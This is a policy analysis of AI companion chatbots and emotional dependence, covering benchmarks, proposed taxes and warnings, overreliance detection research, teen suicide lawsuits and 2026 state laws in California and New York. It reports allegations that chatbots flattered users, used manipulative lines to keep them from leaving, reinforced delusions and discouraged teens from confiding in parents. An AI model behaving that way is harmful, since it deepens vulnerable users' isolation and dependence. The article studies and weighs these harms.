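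All four models are out of date, and the scoring is debatable. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, although a follow-up question to a grieving person may just be kind. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three AI judges instead of one and found that they gave three different labels in only about 1.57% of judgments. With three possible labels, judges choosing at random would do so 22% of the time. But AI judges can agree because they share a bias, and their agreement doesn't show whether a reply makes anyone dependent.

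Pataranutaporn is working on a benchmark too. In a May 2025 interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, he said he wanted tests of whether a model makes people lonelier or more dependent. By 2026 he had a trial version, which he described in KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*. Experts in fields such as learning and mental health write scenarios and decide which behaviors should score well. The test is a compromise with the essay's proposal because it scores the model's behavior and relies on experts to predict the effect on people.

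### Warnings

Pataranutaporn also wants to turn the benchmark scores into a "nutrition label" that would show buyers, for example, how sycophantic a model is. The essay suggested a blunter warning, modeled on the gruesome pictures on cigarette packages. A warning requires no monitoring and leaves the choice with the user, so it raises the fewest objections about liberty.

People may not believe such a warning, though. In the 2023 experiment on beliefs about a chatbot, most people told that it would try to deceive them did not come to think it malicious. A warning might still work on the people it convinces, since the suspicious group's conversations grew colder. Cigarette warnings also rest on decades of evidence about disease, while an honest warning about AI companions would have to say that some studies link heavy use with dependence and that nobody is sure why.

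### A tax on engagement

Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest that a tax on engagement could encourage people to use AI regularly but for short periods. Mahari described the underlying problem as one of incentives, since heavier use earns the company more but does users more harm. The state would measure how much people use a service and charge the company accordingly, which would reduce its profit from each extra hour.

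He also saw how the tax could fail. A company might pass it on to customers, and the heaviest users, who may be the most vulnerable, would pay the most. If their use is compulsive, a higher price may not reduce it much. A tax on hours would also apply to someone who spends all afternoon writing code with a chatbot, unless the law could separate companionship from work, and many people use the same chatbot for both.

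The authors would spend the money from an engagement tax on things that bring people together, such as parks and art centers, much as state lotteries fund education. The comparison is awkward because a state that funds schools through a lottery has a reason to want people to keep buying tickets, and a state that funded parks through an engagement tax would have a similar reason to want heavy use.

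### Rules that adapt to each user

Legal dynamism is the idea that a rule should adjust automatically to measured conditions. Sandy Pentland, an MIT professor, and Mahari explained it in 2022 with the example of a speed limit. Lawmakers would set an objective (fewer accidents), measures of success (accidents per day and average journey time) and a range within which the limit may move (70 to 100 kilometers per hour). The limit would vary with traffic and road conditions, and auditors would keep checking the results. They wanted lawmakers to test such a rule before launching it and to agree on the permitted range, because people need laws to be stable.

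Under the essay's proposal, a companion could become more engaging, charming or flirtatious if the user wished, as long as the user showed no signs of isolation or addiction. This wouldn't restrict most people, so it answers the objection about liberty better than a ban would. But the company would have to infer isolation from intimate conversations, unlike a road authority, which can count accidents. Mahari called this kind of monitoring invasive and said the approach would require "a ton of data collection", which a company could use to protect its users or to exploit them.

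Accuracy is also a problem. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a companion app has 10,000 users, 200 of them at risk, and a detector that classifies 90% of each group correctly.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At risk | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not at risk | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,160 people, and only 180 of them, about 16%, are at risk. The other 980 would have their companion become colder for no good reason. The percentage is low because few users are at risk. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were, about 69% of the people the same detector flagged would be at risk. Running the test daily would make the problem worse. If errors on different days were independent, the app would wrongly flag more than half of the people not at risk within a week.

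Even a correct flag could cause harm, because the companion would withdraw from someone who is already isolated. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes a user who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight" after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A dynamic rule could, by design, cause the same experience for individual users who are already lonely.

### Detecting overreliance in real conversations

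Researchers have also tested how well AI can spot such signs. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analyzed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviors linked to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgment about one's feelings. They found at least one in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They also found harm connected to the AI, such as distress or lost confidence, in 12 conversations (10.5%).

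Even if all 12 conversations with visible harm were among the 72, a system that reacted to any single behavior would flag six conversations for each harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting only on recurring combinations of behaviors. Their count of harms also includes "dependency", which is hard to separate from the reliance that is supposed to predict it.

The researchers then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviors. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup met the researchers' standard. No setup met it for saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people or for returning to the AI compulsively, which are close to the isolation and addiction that the dynamic rule depends on. These two behaviors were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second, so the test provides little evidence about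 whether a detector could learn to find them. Compulsive return may not show up in a transcript at all, and an app's login records would be a better place to look for it.

The 12 successes may not carry over to a working app. For each behavior, the researchers tried many setups on the same conversations and reported the best one, which inflates the results. The target behavior also appeared in one in five test messages, whereas in the full set of conversations, claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in 16 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 800. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 127 false alarms to find at most 16 real cases.

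Nguyen and colleagues suggest mild responses for this reason. For example, if a user keeps asking the AI what to feel, the AI could ask for the user's own view before giving advice. They argue that more intrusive measures need stronger evidence, and that an automated flag alone should never justify a drastic measure.

### A prompt after six hours

Mahari suggested on Pondering AI that a much simpler measure might be enough. After six hours of use in a day, an app could ask whether everything was all right or, in a stricter version, lock the user out for the next day or so. The app would only need to track time, so nobody would have to analyze private conversations. False alarms are tolerable with a prompt because it takes only a few seconds to dismiss. A lockout is more disruptive, and a determined user could get around it by opening a rival app.

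Hours of use are a crude measure of dependence. A six-hour limit would catch someone who spends one Sunday on a long story but miss someone who consults a companion for five minutes before every decision. The survey by Milton and colleagues suggests that counting how often people return might identify more dependent users. This would require no more private information than counting hours.

### Companies out of reach

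All these safeguards depend on companies obeying the law. Mahari and Pataranutaporn warn that regulation may drive providers to jurisdictions with looser rules, and Mahari worried about fly-by-night companies that no regulator can reach. He said it is hard to build a large language model but not to put a companion interface on an existing one. National barriers around the internet would be difficult to enforce and would also cause harm.

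He concluded that the safest companion would also have to be the best one, so that people would choose it freely, but he didn't know whether that was feasible. The British trial is somewhat encouraging, since people came to like the more reserved models more over the month and found them just as helpful. But they still found the relationship-seeking models more engaging at the end, and a company has to win over new users in the first session, when the difference is greatest.

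## Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots

In their 2024 essay, Mahari and Pataranutaporn complained that lawmakers showed little interest in what AI companions might do to people. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Much of the pressure for these laws came from parents who had lost children to suicide.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the app had drawn her son into an abusive relationship and made him dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward without ruling on whether they were true. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over their chatbots in early 2026, as the New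 York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes. Garcia's was one of them, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict liability can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They allege that OpenAI chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm, although it had the technology to do so and used it to block requests for copyrighted material. Senator Steve Padilla's office, which later sponsored a California law in Adam's memory, has said that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more than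 Adam did. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 12 others so they could share evidence and legal rulings, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' allegations remain unproven.

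The case against OpenAI could show whether courts will treat a chatbot's design as a product defect, as Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero has proposed for harmful companion algorithms. A verdict against the company would not show that companions are addictive, because a chatbot could respond terribly to a suicidal teenager without making anyone dependent.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They used the same lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints, as Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had already sued in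 June.

One of the states' allegations closely resembles the essay's argument. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. The states say the company then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

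OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures make it unlikely that the typical teenager is dependent on it, but they are weak evidence about heavy users, who are most at risk of dependence.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which they have also used against social media companies. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children.

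### What the twelve state laws require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| Duty | Which of the twelve states |
| --- | --- |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | All |
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All |
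| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Do more for users in repeated or severe crisis | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and, in limited cases, Georgia |

The duty to disclose that a companion is a machine does little about the problem that Mahari and Pataranutaporn describe. They worry that people grow attached to companions they know are machines. The warning proposed in their essay would have told users about the risk of dependence.

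The extra duties for minors are more relevant. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for engagement and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Colorado bans points or rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Slot machines pay out this way, so the rule targets a design that encourages compulsive use.

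Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services. Under most of the other laws, a company that has taken reasonable measures may be in compliance even if its chatbot occasionally gives a harmful response. A language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, so a strict court could find that Connecticut's law allows very few companions to be offered to minors. At the least, companies would need to test what users can make their products do before offering them to minors.

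### Time limits and audits in California

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, required a suicide protocol for all users and, for those a company knew to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

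*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits anyone under 18 to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the settings. This is a clear example of regulation by design, and it is much stricter than the six-hour check that Mahari suggested. If OpenAI's average is right, few teenagers would reach the limit on ChatGPT, so it would mostly affect heavy users. However, the two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child could continue on a rival app.

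Companies must also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The memory rule may do little to reduce attachment. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made almost no difference to attachment, although the participants were adults.

SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, praising a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Another clause, on discouraging breaks, would cover most of the attempts to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, though perhaps not the "one more thing" line that kept people longest. The law bans dark patterns by name, but only in the design of safety features and parental controls.

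Parental alerts are less automatic than the sponsors' description suggests. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

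SB 1119 requires a company that admits children to assess the risks to them, reduce those risks and publish a safety policy before it releases a new or substantially changed companion. Mahari and Pataranutaporn wanted tests with real users, including vulnerable ones, but the law lets a company rely on public benchmarks if it explains why it ran no other tests. Every two years the company must test its safety controls with children and parents, but only to check that they can find and use the controls. The law does not list dependence as a harm to assess. Dependence would count only if it amounted to severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child", a standard that may leave out harms that affect only unusually vulnerable children.

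Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029, or before launch for products released later, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and these probably include most makers of specialist companion apps.

Unless lawmakers fix it, the new law could also leave children in California with less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for that change, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California laws do. The new safeguards don't start until July 1.

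### New York's ban on twelve features

New York's 2025 law covered only disclosure and suicidal users. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. As the legislature passed it, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits companies from giving minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. Seven of them concern how the chatbot relates to its user:

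- Suggesting that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions.
- Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user.
- Offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals.
- Flattery or sycophancy.
- Asking about the user's emotions without being prompted.
- Using personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier.
- Putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.

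The other five cover sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or drug use, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, deception about being a machine, and any other features the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors.

Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* calls the New York bill "design-based". Of the state laws described here, it is the closest to what Mahari and Pataranutaporn proposed, and it targets the flattery and simulated affection that they blame for addiction. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased adults' attachment without measurably worsening their emotional or social health, so New York's ban seems more likely to reduce attachment than to prevent harm.

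The clause on engagement still allows a company to design a chatbot to keep children talking, as long as this does not override its safety guardrails.

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Banned |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for safety | No personal information from earlier sessions |
| Time limits | One hour per session, two per day | None |
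| Independent audits | Yes, for large companies at first | None |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

The difference over memory could matter in an emergency. If a child tells a chatbot on Monday about suicidal thoughts, California lets it use that information on Tuesday to keep the child safe. New York's text has no such exception.

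### The proposals that no state adopted

Tobey and colleagues list no tax on engagement among the duties in the twelve laws, and neither of the newer laws contains one. None of these laws adopts the form of legal dynamism the essay suggested, in which a companion becomes less charming as its user becomes more isolated. The suicide protocols do respond to a user's state of mind, but they are triggered by a crisis rather than by dependence, and they offer a referral without changing the companion's personality.

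Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Companies would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The assessments would require the close monitoring that Mahari called invasive, and they would face the same problem with false alarms.

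### What adults get

Mahari has worried that rules aimed only at minors neglect adults, and the state laws do protect adults less. For adults, they require disclosure and a suicide protocol, and some states also ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Washington also forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. SB 1119 sets no default time limits for adults, and New York's law doesn't protect users from flattery once a company has established that they are adults.

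Lawmakers have set the strictest rules for minors. They have good reason to treat adults differently, because the objection that Mahari and Pataranutaporn raised about meddling in private relationships is much weaker for a 13-year-old. But researchers have studied minors least, and the main trials of chatbot dependence enrolled adults.

Some of the rules will still affect adults. In New York, a company must check a user's age before providing any of the banned features, and generally can't take a user's word that they are an adult. In California, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult may therefore have to prove their age to get an affectionate companion.

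The European Union's AI Act offers adults broader protection in principle. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. A companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving might break the rule on manipulation, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and delaying a user's departure falls far short of that.

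### Objections to the new laws

ITIF argues that parents should decide how their children use chatbots, because a feature that harms one child may help another. It calls government time limits a blunt tool that children can evade by opening extra accounts, and expects court challenges on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. California's law partly addresses the concern about parental choice by letting parents change the limits. But if a parent never links an account, the child must keep the default limits, even if the child uses chatbots sensibly.

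ITIF also says "addiction" is not a scientifically or medically accurate term for chatbot use. The low dependence scores in the trials give this some support. But neither SB 1119 nor New York's law mentions addiction, and a legislature can stop a chatbot from telling a child that it loves them whether or not chatbot use is a medical addiction.

The think tank ITIF is less convincing on sycophancy. It cites a study in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that removing the trait would take away what many users want. Mahari and Pataranutaporn would agree that users want it, which is why they are worried. ITIF argues more convincingly that what one person considers polite, another may consider sycophantic. California at least limits its rule to praise that is "disproportionate to the context", while New York's text defines neither flattery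 nor sycophancy.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, made a similar criticism in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). She said several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a child asks a chatbot which of two poems is better, an answer might count as a personal opinion, which the law bans even when the child asks for it. If the child mentions a terrible day at school, a kind follow-up question might count as unsolicited. Because companies face $25,000 per violation, they may make their chatbots curt.

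The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the bill covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The final text exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so it could still cover a general homework helper. In California, a startup group complained that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill's revenue threshold for audits spares them that expense until 2032.

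### Congress and the companies

A federal law could replace these differing state rules with one standard, but Congress has not passed one. In April 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that includes provisions on chatbots. In late October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump was warning states not to regulate it themselves.

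Some companies have voluntarily added protections for minors, which they can reverse whenever they choose. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which goes further than California or New York requires. Meta blocks teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior and accounts, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls.
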